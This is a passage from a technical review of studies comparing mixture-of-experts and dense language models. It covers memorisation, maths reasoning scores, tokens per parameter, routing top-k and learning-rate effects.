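Jelassi and colleagues also looked for signs that MoEs solve maths problems partly from memory. They measured each model's generalization gap, which is its accuracy on problems from its training data minus its accuracy on new problems of the same kind.

The training problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a set of 1.8 million solutions that Mixtral 8x7B generated for problems from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Jelassi and colleagues sampled 1,319 problems similar to those in GSM8K and 5,000 similar to those in MATH, to match the sizes of the two test sets. Among models with more than 159 million total parameters, the MoEs had a larger gap between training and test accuracy than the dense models on both benchmarks, which suggests that MoEs are more prone to memorising problems or solutions.

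The models had many chances to memorise a particular problem and its answer, even though, as Jelassi and colleagues point out, they went through OpenMathInstruct only once. Its problems come from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, which contain only about 15,000 problems between them, so each problem appears with about 120 solutions on average. The maths collection also includes three copies of MetaMathQA, which contains rewritten versions of problems from the same two sources.

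A wider gap between scores on training problems and new ones does not by itself show that memorisation harms reasoning. If one model scores 60 per cent on training problems and 40 on new ones, and another scores 80 and 45, the second has a gap of 35 points instead of 20 but is better at new problems. Memorisation could simply improve scores on the training problems.

A larger gap between scores on training problems and new ones can also arise without more memorisation. At equal total parameters, the MoEs scored lower than the dense models on the maths tests. If a dense model and an MoE both scored 70 per cent on training problems, but the dense model scored 45 on new ones and the MoE 35, the MoE's gap would be 10 points larger only because it did worse on the new problems. To show stronger memorisation, the MoE would have to score higher on the training problems than a dense model with the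 same score on new ones. The reported comparison matches the models by total parameters and does not separate stronger memorisation from weaker performance on new problems.

### Comparing models with equal perplexity

To compare models at equal perplexity, Jelassi and colleagues measured how well each model predicted 5,000 unseen sequences from the same sources as its training text, then plotted benchmark scores against this perplexity. At the same perplexity, MoEs outperformed dense models on world knowledge and scored about the same on commonsense and maths. The Google researchers had seen a similar lead on TriviaQA with their Switch models in 2021, but their dense models often did better on language understanding.

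Two models with the same average error can be good at predicting different things. One might know more names and dates, while the other might follow an argument more reliably. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that the MoE design favours reducing error through memorisation, and that MoEs therefore "prioritize" memorisation over other abilities.

The MoEs' higher scores on world knowledge fit this explanation, but their equal scores on reasoning do not. If MoEs had learned facts at the expense of reasoning, they should have scored lower than dense models on the reasoning tests at equal perplexity. They may store more facts because they have more total parameters. An MoE needs fewer active parameters than a dense model to reach the same perplexity, but it may need many more total parameters. On this reading, the MoE reasons as well with less computation and recalls more facts, but it needs more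 memory.

Comparing models at equal loss leaves out any improvement that comes from experts lowering the loss itself. The comparison can therefore show whether experts affect recall more than their effect on overall prediction would suggest, but not the full benefit of adding them.

### Width and active parameters rise together

Jelassi and colleagues attribute reasoning performance to active parameters in some places and to width in others, but their experiments could not separate the two. All the models in each experiment had the same number of layers, and every token used two experts, so the only way to increase an MoE's active parameters was to make the whole model wider.

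Widening a model lengthens its vectors and enlarges both attention and the experts, and any of these changes could improve reasoning. The graph proof focuses on vector length, but a wider model's feed-forward layers also do more computation, which might help even if the vectors stayed the same length.

The results of Jelassi and colleagues are consistent with all the possible explanations, but these lead to different designs. If reasoning depends on width and attention, developers should make models wider and could keep the experts small. If it depends on computation per token, they could keep the width the same and send each token to more experts. They could also add layers, which the theory of deeper transformers suggests can sometimes make up for limited width.

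*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) sets out the choices that their design tied together but that can vary separately: the number of experts, the size of each expert and the number of experts each token uses. For example, if each expert is a quarter the size of a dense feed-forward layer, a token must use four of them to match the dense layer's active parameters. In an MoE block of width 1,024 with 64 full-sized experts, going from top-2 to top-4 routing would raise the active weights from 10.5 to 16.8 million without changing attention or the width. Such an experiment can test whether more computation in the experts improves reasoning at a fixed width.

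By the same calculation, an MoE has somewhat more active parameters than a dense model of equal width, because Jelassi and colleagues gave each expert the same inner width as the dense feed-forward layer but sent each token to two experts. Part of the improvement from a dense model to an MoE with 8 experts could therefore come from the additional computation. The comparison between 8 and 64 experts does not have this problem, so it is better evidence for how experts affect a score.

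### Training data and model size

The clearest contrast in the results is between trivia questions and maths problems, but the study tested no model on both, and the models for each were trained on different texts. The general and maths texts differ in subject, in the amount of repetition and in how closely they resemble the tests, so a difference between the two sets of scores might reflect the training data as well as the contrast between recall and reasoning. The comparison between world knowledge and commonsense avoids this problem because the same models were tested on both, but the commonsense tests measure reasoning less clearly.

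The general collection also included three copies of the training sets for all five world-knowledge tests and most of the commonsense tests, which Jelassi and colleagues added to make the models familiar with the form of the questions. These sets did not contain the test questions themselves, and the dense models were trained on the same data. However, a model with a large memory could benefit if a test question closely resembled one from training. The scores therefore measure how well models recall facts after practice with similar questions, which may differ from how well they recall facts from ordinary text alone.

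Jelassi and colleagues used a single learning rate of 0.001 for every model in the pre-training experiments, from the narrowest MoE to a dense model 4,096 wide. They had tried four rates in the phone-book and graph experiments. Large models usually need lower rates than small ones, so some of the pre-trained models may have performed worse than they could have. If the rate was too high for the widest dense models, the experiment would have understated their lead on reasoning at equal total parameters, but this is a guess without further runs.

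The models that Jelassi and colleagues tested were also small. OLMoE, the open model whose code they used, has 1 billion active parameters and 7 billion total, more than three times the total of their largest model. It trained on 5 trillion tokens (Muennighoff et al., 2024), about 80 times as much text as their models did. Kimi K3 is more than a thousand times as large as their largest model. Small models solve few competition problems, and benefits that require several reliable steps in a row might appear only at larger sizes.

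Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They expect the pattern to hold for larger models because it has a theoretical basis, but they do not regard that as guaranteed. A proof about a single layer only modestly supports the prediction, and experiments on larger models would be more convincing.

Another limitation is that the amount of training data stayed fixed as the number of parameters grew. A model with 2.1 billion parameters received 30 tokens per parameter, while one with 16 million received almost 4,000. Adding experts to an MoE therefore also reduced the data per parameter. Reasoning might have levelled off because of this relative shortage of data rather than a limit on what experts can contribute.

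Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) investigated this possibility in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, the nearest independent follow-up. They trained families of MoEs with different total parameters, active parameters and top-k values. Like Jelassi and colleagues, they found that recall improves with more parameters. Reasoning scores depended on the number of tokens per parameter and were best at an intermediate value. These results support the difference between the two abilities but give a more specific explanation than width alone.

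Nakamura and colleagues report that, among models with the same training loss, those with more active computation reason better. This conflicts with the earlier study by Jelassi and colleagues, which found about equal reasoning scores at equal perplexity, although the dense models had more active parameters. The two studies use different models, and Nakamura and colleagues measure prediction error on the training text, while Jelassi and colleagues measure it on text kept out of training. Models that match on one measure may differ on the other, because a model that has memorised much of its training text can have a low error on it without predicting new text equally well.

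## When more experts lower maths scores

In Jelassi and colleagues' models, maths scores levelled off as the number of experts grew. Nakamura and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained larger models and saw maths scores rise and then fall, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. Width and computation per token always rose together in the earlier study, but Nakamura and colleagues varied both the width and the number of experts each token uses, so their results help to separate the two.

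### The range of models

All the models follow the Mixtral design, and most have 16 layers. They are 512, 1,024 or 2,048 wide and have 8 to 256 experts per layer, or at most 128 at the largest width. Each token uses 2, 4, 8 or 16 experts per layer. An expert's inner width is twice that of the model, so each expert in the widest models has about 25 million weights. Active parameters range from 170 million at width 512 with 2 experts per token to 7.1 billion at width 2,048 with 16.

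In the main experiments, every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens: 43 billion of web text, 32 billion of maths, 49 billion of scientific and reference texts, and 1 billion of code. Nakamura and colleagues could therefore test the same models on both trivia and maths, whereas Jelassi and colleagues had used separate models for each. They measured memorization with TriviaQA and HellaSwag, and reasoning with GSM8K and GSM-Plus, a set of 10,552 altered GSM8K problems that tests whether a model can still solve problems after small changes.

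### Lower loss with lower maths scores

With width and top-k fixed, adding experts lowered the loss on both the training text and held-out text. TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores rose steadily. Scores on the maths benchmarks GSM8K and GSM-Plus rose up to a certain number of experts and then fell.

The first version of the paper includes a chart of how many of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems each of five models solved. The models are all 2,048 wide, use two experts per token and have about 1.5 billion active parameters. Reading the bars in the order of their labels gives these results, with total parameters calculated from the models' dimensions:

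| Experts per layer | Total parameters | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9B | 339 | 25.7% |
| 16 | 7.1B | 373 | 28.3% |
| 32 | 13.6B | 325 | 24.6% |
| 64 | 26.4B | 317 | 24.0% |
| 128 | 52.2B | 266 | 20.2% |

The largest model stores 13 times as many weights as the smallest but solved 73 fewer problems. On a test of this length, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points. The 8-point fall from 16 to 128 experts is far larger than that, but the 2.6-point rise from 8 to 16 could be chance. The models also solved different problems, as only 60 were solved by all five and 701 were solved by at least one.

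These counts are more useful for comparing the five models than for giving exact scores. An appendix table in the current version lists the 16-expert model at 31.8 per cent on GSM8K instead of 28.3, perhaps because of a different prompt or scoring rule.

Maths performance also declines on a measure that gives partial credit, so the decline is not just an effect of marking each answer right or wrong. Nakamura and colleagues measured each model's error in predicting the tokens of the correct answer. On maths, this error fell and then rose as experts were added. Models with more active parameters reached a lower minimum error, and their error began to rise only at a lower training loss.

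### More computation per token

Nakamura and colleagues propose two causes for the decline. Sparse models may do too little computation on each token, and they may have too little training data for the number of weights they store.

Among models with the same training loss, those with a larger top-k did better at maths but about the same on TriviaQA and HellaSwag. A model with top-2 routing can match the loss of one with top-8 routing if it has more experts, so extra computation helped maths more than extra storage did.

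Comparing models at equal loss doesn't show whether the top-2 model does worse because it computes less or because it has more weights to train. At equal tokens per parameter, which here means equal total parameters, a larger top-k again gave better maths scores. For example, a model of width 2,048 with 32 experts stores 13.6 billion parameters whatever its top-k, but it uses 1.5 billion of them per token with top-2 routing and 7.1 billion with top-16. Training the top-16 model takes nearly five times as much computation, so the result shows that extra computation helps, but not that a larger top-k is the best way to use it.

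These results also bear on whether reasoning depends on width. Raising top-k without changing width leaves attention and vector length unchanged, so the improvement must come from the experts. Nakamura and colleagues add that changing top-k has a negligible effect if the number of active parameters stays the same. In their design, keeping that number the same while raising top-k means making the model narrower. A model of width 1,024 with top-16 routing has 1.9 billion active parameters, between the 1.5 billion and 2.3 billion of models twice as wide with top-2 and top-4. If such models do about equally well at maths, computation per token matters more than width at these sizes. This doesn't contradict the graph proof, because school maths problems may not reach the limit that width sets.

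A larger top-k also trains each expert on more tokens. If the router spreads tokens evenly over 128 experts, each expert receives about 2 billion tokens with top-2 routing and about 16 billion with top-16. The better maths scores might come from better-trained experts as well as from more computation on each token.

Using more experts per token only after training did not help much. Nakamura and colleagues took a model 2,048 wide with 128 experts, trained with top-2 routing, and ran it with 4, 8 or 16 experts per token. Doubling top-k sometimes improved the accuracy of single answers, but with majority voting over many attempts, the original top-2 setting did best. A larger top-k apparently has to be used during training to help much, and its two possible benefits are hard to tell apart there.

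*Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) also found that a larger top-k helps with tasks that combine familiar elements in new ways. Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained transformers with eight experts per layer on SRAVEN, a set of artificial puzzles in which the model must work out the rules behind a three-by-three grid. Each puzzle combines one to eight rules, and they kept a quarter of the possible combinations out of training. On these unseen combinations, top-1 routing did worst at every level of difficulty. Top-2 routing did about as well as larger values on easy puzzles but worse on hard ones. On puzzles with four or more rules, the best top-k was roughly the number of rules.

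Zhao and colleagues used eight experts in every model, so their puzzle results support the benefit of a larger top-k but cannot show whether adding experts lowers scores. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those with a larger top-k again used more computation.

Their second experiment changed top-k in the already trained Mixtral 8x7B and tested it on Skill-Mix, in which a model writes a short text showing several language skills at once and GPT-4 grades it. With the usual two experts per token, Mixtral got full marks on every text that required one or two skills and on none that required four. With four experts, the share of texts with full marks rose to a fifth for four skills but fell to a fifth for one skill. The reported margins of error fit a sample of about five texts per setting, so this is weak evidence that extra experts help a trained model with harder tasks.

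### Tokens per parameter

The other proposed cause is the amount of training data per parameter. Nakamura and colleagues found that maths accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, while TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores kept improving as the ratio fell below 20. With 125 billion training tokens, a ratio of 20 corresponds to 6.25 billion total parameters.

How many experts a model can have before it reaches that point depends on its width. A 16-layer model of width d with E experts has about

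16(6E + 4)d² + 2Vd

parameters. In each layer, an expert has 6d² weights and attention has 4d². The last term covers the vectors for the V = 99,487 different tokens in the vocabulary, at the input and at the output. Dividing 125 billion by the total gives the tokens per parameter:

| Experts per layer | Width 512 | Width 1,024 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 390 | 116 | 32 |
| 16 | 240 | 66 | 18 |
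| 32 | 135 | 36 | 9 |
| 64 | 72 | 19 | 5 |
| 128 | 37 | 9 | 2 |
| 256 | 19 | 5 | not trained |

The ratio of tokens to parameters is closest to 20 with 256 experts at width 512, 64 at width 1,024 and 16 at width 2,048. As the explanation predicts, the model with 16 experts at width 2,048 did best in the GSM8K counts above. The table also helps to explain why Nakamura and colleagues found that sparser models did better at maths with few active parameters, and denser models with many. Even with 256 experts, the narrowest models hardly drop below 20 tokens per parameter.

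The levelling-off that Jelassi and colleagues observed would also fit this account. Their largest models had about 30 tokens per parameter, which is close to the proposed peak but not past it.

But the main experiments cannot show that the ratio of training tokens to total parameters itself matters. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio changed only when the number of total parameters did. Maths scores might peak at about 6 billion total parameters whatever the amount of data. A well-known rule for dense models also recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, but this match does not settle the question. The rule describes how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text, whereas extra experts add almost no computation per token.

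One appendix experiment did change the amount of data. Nakamura and colleagues trained the model of width 2,048 with 16 experts and top-2 routing on 1 trillion tokens, which raised the ratio from about 18 to 140. Its accuracy, in per cent, changed as follows:

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9 | 42.6 | 31.8 | 18.8 |
| 1 trillion | 53.5 | 53.8 | 36.3 | 21.4 |

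Training on eight times as much text nearly doubled the TriviaQA score but added only 4.5 points on GSM8K. This appears to contradict the idea that reasoning needs data and recall needs parameters. Nakamura and colleagues attribute the difference to the added text, most of which came from the general web because good maths text was scarce. Their list of sources supports this explanation. Maths made up about a quarter of the 125 billion tokens in the shorter run but only about 7 per cent of the collection used for the longer one, so the model saw only about twice as much maths.

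The result suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the amount, which a ratio based on all tokens doesn't reflect. It also shows that recall benefits greatly from more data. The finding that recall improves at lower ratios applies when researchers add parameters without changing the text.

### Parameters for knowledge, data for code

*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the idea that different skills need different proportions of parameters and data. With a fixed amount of training computation, doubling a model's size halves the text it can train on. At each of nine computation budgets, the researchers trained models of various sizes between 40 million and 8 billion parameters. They then looked for the size that gave the lowest error on answers to knowledge questions and on programming tasks. They used code as a stand-in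 for reasoning because reasoning is difficult to define.

Knowledge questions favoured larger models than general text prediction did, while code favoured smaller models trained on more text. To test whether the training data explained this, Roberts and colleagues repeated the experiment with different mixtures at the smallest compute budget. As they raised the share of code from about 11 to over 80 per cent, the best model size for code increased. Knowledge still required more parameters than code when each had the same share of relevant text. The difference between the skills therefore seems real, but the best ratio of tokens to parameters for either depends on the mixture. If the same is true of MoEs, the peak near 20 tokens per parameter may hold only for Nakamura and colleagues' mixture.

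Roberts and colleagues' results do not explain why maths scores fall. In their experiments, the total computation is fixed, so a model with more parameters trains on less text. Adding experts changes neither the amount of text nor the computation per token, so their results suggest that it should help reasoning less than recall, but not make reasoning worse. Something else must cause the decline, and the obvious candidate is that each expert receives too few tokens.

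### Attempts to remove the decline

A maths score measured straight after pre-training may underestimate what a model can do, since developers usually train models further and let them use more computation on each answer. Nakamura and colleagues first tried reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and training favours those that earn a higher reward than the others. Training on either GSM8K's own training problems or MATH, a set of competition problems, improved the scores but did not remove the decline.

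When each model wrote 128 solutions per problem and gave the most common answer, accuracy rose, but models with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. As the number of solutions increased to 1,024, the accuracy lost from having too many experts gradually shrank with top-8 routing but grew with top-2. Extra solutions may therefore compensate for too many experts when each token uses several of them.

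Another possibility was that the sparser models had memorised practice problems. The training text included GSM8K's training set and billions of tokens of artificial problems derived from it. Nakamura and colleagues replaced these sources, about 6 billion tokens, with more of the remaining maths text. The models scored lower on GSM8K, but their scores still varied with the number of experts in the same way, both for single answers and for majority votes. This pattern changed somewhat after reinforcement learning, and they left the reasons for later work.

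The pattern also appeared in code. Nakamura and colleagues trained new models on 95 billion tokens of Python code, including four passes over the same material, and 30 billion tokens of web text. They measured how often a model's first program was correct on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. In models with more active parameters, adding experts beyond a certain point again lowered the scores, while TriviaQA and HellaSwag scores continued to improve. HumanEval has only 164 problems and MBPP 378, so small differences between models mean little. But the agreement with maths makes it less likely that the decline is specific to GSM8K.

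Maths scores still followed tokens per parameter in much the same way when the models had twice as many layers (32). In theory, more layers can make up for limited width on some graph problems, but here they did not make up for a shortage of data.

### Learning rate and overfitting

The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights. Nakamura and colleagues varied it from 0.0002 to 0.0064 in models with 16 experts and top-2 routing, and in other runs they varied the size of the initial weights. Among runs that reached the same training loss, those with lower learning rates or smaller initial weights did better at maths. Scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag hardly differed. Models with the same training loss can therefore differ in maths ability even when they have the same number of experts.

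In the main experiments, loss fell on both training text and new text, but better text prediction stopped leading to better maths scores. Nakamura and colleagues suggested in the first version of their paper that very sparse models overfit. Overfitting normally means that a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on new text, so these models did not overfit in that sense.

A common explanation of overfitting also does not fit the learning-rate results well. Researchers often associate good performance on new data with flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely change the predictions. Higher learning rates produced flatter solutions in these runs, but lower rates gave better maths scores at equal loss. Too many experts and a high learning rate may both lead training to solutions that predict text well without doing maths well, though the experiments do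 not identify what those solutions have in common.

The sensitivity to learning rate also weakens the main result a little. Nakamura and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0004 for every model in the main experiments, and their learning-rate tests did not include models with 64 or 128 experts. They write that the effect of sparsity persists when they control for learning rate, but a different rate might still improve the sparsest models more than the others and so reduce the decline.

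### HellaSwag as memorization or reasoning

Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag as a test of memorization, while Jelassi and colleagues had placed it with the commonsense tests on the reasoning side. But Nakamura and colleagues also call it "commonsense reasoning" when they describe the tests in their paper, as does co-author Rio Yokota in the slides for a talk with the same title as the paper (Yokota, 2025). Yokota also summarises the tokens-per-parameter result in those slides.

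If HellaSwag counts as reasoning, then reasoning in general did not get worse with more experts in Nakamura and colleagues' main experiments. Of the three reasoning tests, HellaSwag improved steadily, and only the two built from school maths problems declined. Counting HellaSwag as memorization in the earlier study would matter less, since it was one of nine tests in the commonsense average.

Choosing a continuation in HellaSwag is close to what a language model does in pre-training, so scores may plausibly follow the loss whether or not the task involves reasoning. The two studies agree on how adding experts affects performance on trivia questions, and that maths benefits less. HellaSwag provides little evidence about recall or multi-step reasoning, so it is safest to limit the finding of a decline to maths and code.

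### More training data

The main limitation Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge is the amount of training data. In the first version, they note that recent large MoEs train on about a hundred times as many tokens, and they call their own conclusions "suggestive rather than prescriptive". With more text, developers could train larger models without lowering the number of tokens per parameter, so the best design for reasoning might be sparser than in these experiments. They recommend denser models for reasoning only when data are limited, and they expect greater sparsity to remain an advantage when data are abundant.

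The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, would need just over 1 trillion tokens to reach a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. If this ratio determines where maths scores peak, the best number of experts should increase with the amount of training text, provided the text contains enough maths. If the peak depends on total parameters instead, it should stay near 6 billion parameters regardless of the amount of text.

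## Experiments in which added experts also improve reasoning

Other researchers have trained MoEs on much more text per parameter than Nakamura and colleagues' largest models received, or have used the computation an MoE saves to train it on more text. In several of these experiments, reasoning scores rose along with knowledge scores, sometimes by more.

### Equal total parameters and equal computation

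Jelassi and colleagues' dense models used far more compute than MoEs of the same total size. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* compares MoE and dense models with the same total size and the same training compute, so an MoE that uses a fifth of its weights on each token can train on nearly five times as much text as the dense model.

The researchers, at Fudan University, StepFun and other institutions, first searched for a good MoE design. They chose one ordinary feed-forward layer followed by MoE layers with a shared expert, which every token uses in addition to the experts the router picks. They set each run's learning rate and batch size with a formula based on the model's size and the amount of training text. Both earlier studies of language models had used one learning rate for all model sizes.

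They then varied the share of active parameters. Among models with about 2 billion parameters, MoEs with between about 15 and 48 per cent of their parameters active predicted text better than a dense model given the same compute. The best share was about 20 per cent, as it was for the larger models. The MoE with only 9 per cent active did worse than the dense model, even though it trained on 541 billion tokens and the dense model on 65 billion. When total size is fixed, a sparser model uses fewer weights to process each token, and beyond some point training on more text no longer makes up for that.

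The extra text is itself a resource, so the researchers also trained MoEs on the dense model's 68 billion tokens, repeated until the compute matched. They measured prediction error in bits per character, where lower is better. The results for models with about 6.5 billion parameters were as follows:

| Model | Training text | Compute (10²¹ operations) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 68B tokens | 2.86 | 0.4736 |
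| Dense | 130B tokens | 5.45 | 0.4594 |
| MoE, 20% active | 130B tokens | 1.17 | 0.4703 |
| MoE, 20% active | 316B tokens | 2.86 | 0.4543 |
| MoE, 20% active | 68B tokens, 4.65 passes | 2.86 | 0.4590 |

When both models train on 130 billion tokens, the dense model predicts text better than the MoE, in line with Jelassi and colleagues' results at equal total parameters. When both use the same amount of training compute, the MoE predicts better, even if it only trains on repeated passes over the dense model's training text. The MoE's disadvantage at equal size therefore seems to come from using less compute in training.

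The margin at this size probably overstates the MoE's advantage, because the dense model trained on 68 billion tokens had only about 10 tokens per parameter, half of what the researchers consider sufficient. At 2 billion parameters, where the dense model had 30 tokens per parameter, the MoE's lead at equal compute was 0.0064 instead of 0.0193.

### Knowledge and reasoning scores at equal size

The published test scores come from a comparison that is harder for the MoE, because the dense model was trained with nearly twice as much compute. The tests are those listed for fine-tuned models. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and CMMLU is its Chinese counterpart. DROP requires counting or arithmetic based on a supplied passage, MuSR requires several steps of inference from a story, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a collection of difficult tasks, many involving logic.

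| Test | Dense, 130B tokens | MoE, 316B tokens | MoE, 68B tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.26 | 32.92 | 24.57 |
| CMMLU | 31.23 | 31.62 | 32.11 |
| MMLU-Redux | 28.90 | 30.93 | 23.73 |
| MMLU-Pro | 14.12 | 13.59 | 13.59 |
| DROP | 32.32 | 35.13 | 30.93 |
| LiveBench | 16.82 | 18.15 | 16.76 |
| MuSR | 35.98 | 35.58 | 48.94 |
| BBH | 58.02 | 60.01 | 56.07 |
| GSM8K | 13.34 | 15.54 | 11.22 |
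| Gaokao maths | 9.92 | 15.70 | 9.09 |

The MoE trained on 316 billion tokens gained an average of 0.9 points on the four knowledge tests (the first four rows) and 4.0 on the two maths tests. If experts helped only recall, the gain should have been larger on the knowledge tests. On five programming tests, the differences were small, some positive and some negative.

The MoE in this comparison is also half as wide as the dense model (2,048 against 4,096) and has 24 layers instead of 32. Jelassi and colleagues' theory predicts that an MoE with the same total parameters as a dense model can be too narrow for some reasoning tasks. At this size, the MoE did at least as well as the dense model on school maths, so its width evidently did not limit these scores.

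This evidence has limits. The GSM8K lead of 2.2 points has a standard error of about 1.4, so it could be chance. MMLU offers four options per question, so scores near 30 are only slightly above guessing. None of the tests in the table is a closed-book quiz like TriviaQA. The researchers also chart averages for models before fine-tuning, but those averages don't separate memorization from reasoning, because they count BBH as knowledge and Natural Questions, a test of recall, as reasoning.

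The individual scores do not fit well with the researchers' conclusion that repeating text harms knowledge but has little effect on reasoning. The MoE trained on repeated text scored about 4 points lower than the one trained on fresh text on each of GSM8K, BBH and DROP, and nearly 7 points lower on the Gaokao test. Of the three tests that the researchers group as reasoning, it scored lower on DROP and LiveBench, and the average rose only because it scored 13 points higher on MuSR. Its MMLU score of 24.57 is about what guessing would give, but its CMMLU score was no lower, so the model may have failed to answer MMLU questions in the expected form rather than lacked the knowledge.

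Repeating training data also lowered the MoE's GSM8K score below the dense model's, but this does not contradict the paper's title, because the dense model in the table was trained with nearly twice as much distinct text and compute. At strictly equal resources, the clearest evidence for the MoE is its lower prediction error.

After fine-tuning, however, MoEs with less than 20 per cent of their parameters active overtook the dense model on knowledge but stayed well behind in maths. Even in this study, which is favourable to MoEs, maths therefore suffers before knowledge does when total size is fixed and few parameters are active.

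### More experts at the same number of active parameters

The equal-resource experiments trade active parameters for text, so they do not show what happens when a developer only adds experts. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026), a study from Meta, tests this. It mainly studies looping, which means running the same layers several times, but it also compares ordinary models that run each layer once.

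They trained models with 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 billion active parameters. Within each size, they increased the number of experts until each layer had 16 times as many experts as a token uses. They measured reasoning by averaging scores on GSM8K, where the models write out their steps, and BBH, scored as multiple choice.

With equal training compute, more experts consistently raised this average at all three sizes. They also raised the average over all 14 tests. Models of the same active size and compute train on the same number of tokens, so only the number of experts changes within each series. Jelassi and colleagues used the same kind of comparison and found that maths gains levelled off.

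Chen and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. At a budget of 5 × 10²⁰ operations, MoEs with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least 8 times as many experts as a token uses outperformed a dense model with 1.0 billion parameters, both on the reasoning average and overall. The smallest of these MoEs has 1.3 billion total parameters, a width of 768 and 20 layers, while the dense model has a width of 1,280 and 32 layers.

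The MoE in this comparison has more experts and also trains on more text, so the gains within each size are better evidence about the effect of experts alone. The reasoning score is an average of two tests and could hide a fall on one of them. Chen and colleagues published these results as a chart without the separate scores.

### How much text these models had

Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. At their nominal sizes, the 1.3-billion-parameter MoE and the dense model would therefore have trained on

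5 × 10²⁰ / (6 × 0.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 278 billion tokens (MoE)

5 × 10²⁰ / (6 × 1.0 × 10⁹) ≈ 83 billion tokens (dense model)

That is about 214 tokens per total parameter for the MoE and 83 for the dense model.

The real numbers were probably higher, because Chen and colleagues exclude the vectors for the 202,000 vocabulary tokens from their parameter counts. These vectors make up about half of the MoE's 0.3 billion active parameters but only a quarter of the dense model's 1.0 billion. Without them, the budget allows roughly 500 billion tokens for the MoE and 110 billion for the dense model, or about 380 and 110 tokens per total parameter.

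On either calculation, the MoE was trained on at least ten times the 20 tokens per parameter at which maths scores peaked in Nakamura and colleagues' runs. Even the version with 16 times as many experts as a token uses, which stores 2.5 billion parameters, was trained on about 200 tokens per parameter. The two studies agree for the smallest models, since sparser models also did better at maths in Nakamura and colleagues' runs with few active parameters.

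The largest models are harder to reconcile. With 1.0 billion active parameters, the MoE with eight times as many experts has 5.4 billion total parameters, and the one with sixteen times as many has 10.5 billion. At the same budget, both would have trained on about 110 billion tokens, or roughly 20 and 10 tokens per parameter. If the last doubling of experts still improved maths at this size, the peak cannot lie at 20 tokens per parameter, or at 6 billion total parameters, for every model and every mixture of text.

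Such a result would not refute the decline that Nakamura and colleagues measured. Half of the reasoning average comes from BBH, which Nakamura and colleagues did not test in their main runs, and the training texts differ. Their GSM8K comparison also extended much further, to a model with 52 billion parameters trained on about 2 tokens per parameter. Chen and colleagues' experiments show that adding experts can improve reasoning when training text is fairly plentiful, but they include no model trained on so few tokens per parameter.

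### Very small models and very short training

*Slicing and Dicing* includes a test that varies only the amount of training text. The paper covers more than 2,000 training runs of models with about 10 million to 300 million active parameters. In most runs, Li, Kudugunta and colleagues trained the model on about 20 tokens per active parameter, regardless of how many experts it had.

At the two smallest sizes, every MoE predicted text worse than the dense model. When the researchers trained these models for longer, the order reversed:

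| Active parameters | Text in the first runs | Better model | Text in the longer runs | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 200M tokens | Dense | 4B tokens | MoE |
| 20 million | 400M tokens | Dense | 2B tokens | MoE |

So whether experts help can depend on the amount of text alone. But tokens per total parameter cannot explain the reversal, because nearly all the weights in the smallest models belong to the vocabulary and adding experts barely changes the total. The MoE with the fewest expert weights has 9.8 million parameters and the dense model has 9.7 million, so both had about 20 tokens per parameter in the first runs, and the MoE still did worse.

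Short training is a more likely cause. Each training step used about a million tokens, so 200 million tokens allowed only about 190 steps. An untrained router may need more steps than that to learn to send similar tokens to the same experts. In the longer runs, the smaller models trained for about 3,800 steps and the larger ones for about 1,900.

For larger models, extra experts kept lowering the prediction error with much less training text per parameter. The largest MoE has 300 million active parameters and 6.6 billion in total. It trained on about 6 billion tokens, which is 20 per active parameter but less than one per total parameter. Nakamura and colleagues also saw prediction error keep falling while maths scores declined, so a shortage of text that harms maths may not show up in the prediction error.

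The size of the experts also mattered, even with the computation per token held constant. At 50 million active parameters, the best expert size was between a quarter and half that of a dense feed-forward layer, and at 300 million it was an eighth or smaller. Jelassi and colleagues used full-sized experts at every scale, so their larger MoEs may have performed worse than MoEs with the same number of parameters but smaller experts.

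None of this measures reasoning directly. Apart from text prediction, Li and colleagues tested only HellaSwag, MMLU and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about passages). One of their tables also conflicts with their main finding. Over five runs each, an MoE with 50 million active parameters had an average loss of 5.70, compared with 5.38 for the matching dense model, although they report that MoEs of this size usually outperform dense ones. They do not explain the discrepancy.

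### Different kinds of task at equal loss

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) examined how sparsity affects loss and how closely scores on different kinds of task follow that loss. They trained MoEs of many sizes and sparsities with a fixed amount of training compute. When total size was not limited, sparser models always reached a lower loss. The best sparser models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, and were trained on more text.

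They then gave the models a few worked examples of each task and compared scores with pre-training loss:

| Type of task | Sparser and denser models at the same loss |
|---|---|
| Language understanding | About equal |
| Commonsense reasoning | About equal |
| World knowledge | About equal |
| Reading comprehension | Sparser models worse |

For commonsense reasoning, this matches Jelassi and colleagues' results at equal perplexity. If a sparser model reaches a lower loss for the same compute, it should also score higher on commonsense reasoning tests. The two studies disagree about world knowledge, where Jelassi and colleagues found MoEs ahead of dense models at equal perplexity. If Abnar and colleagues are right, experts help recall only as much as they help prediction in general. The two teams used different tests, texts and ranges of sparsity, and no experiment yet shows which of these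 differences matters.

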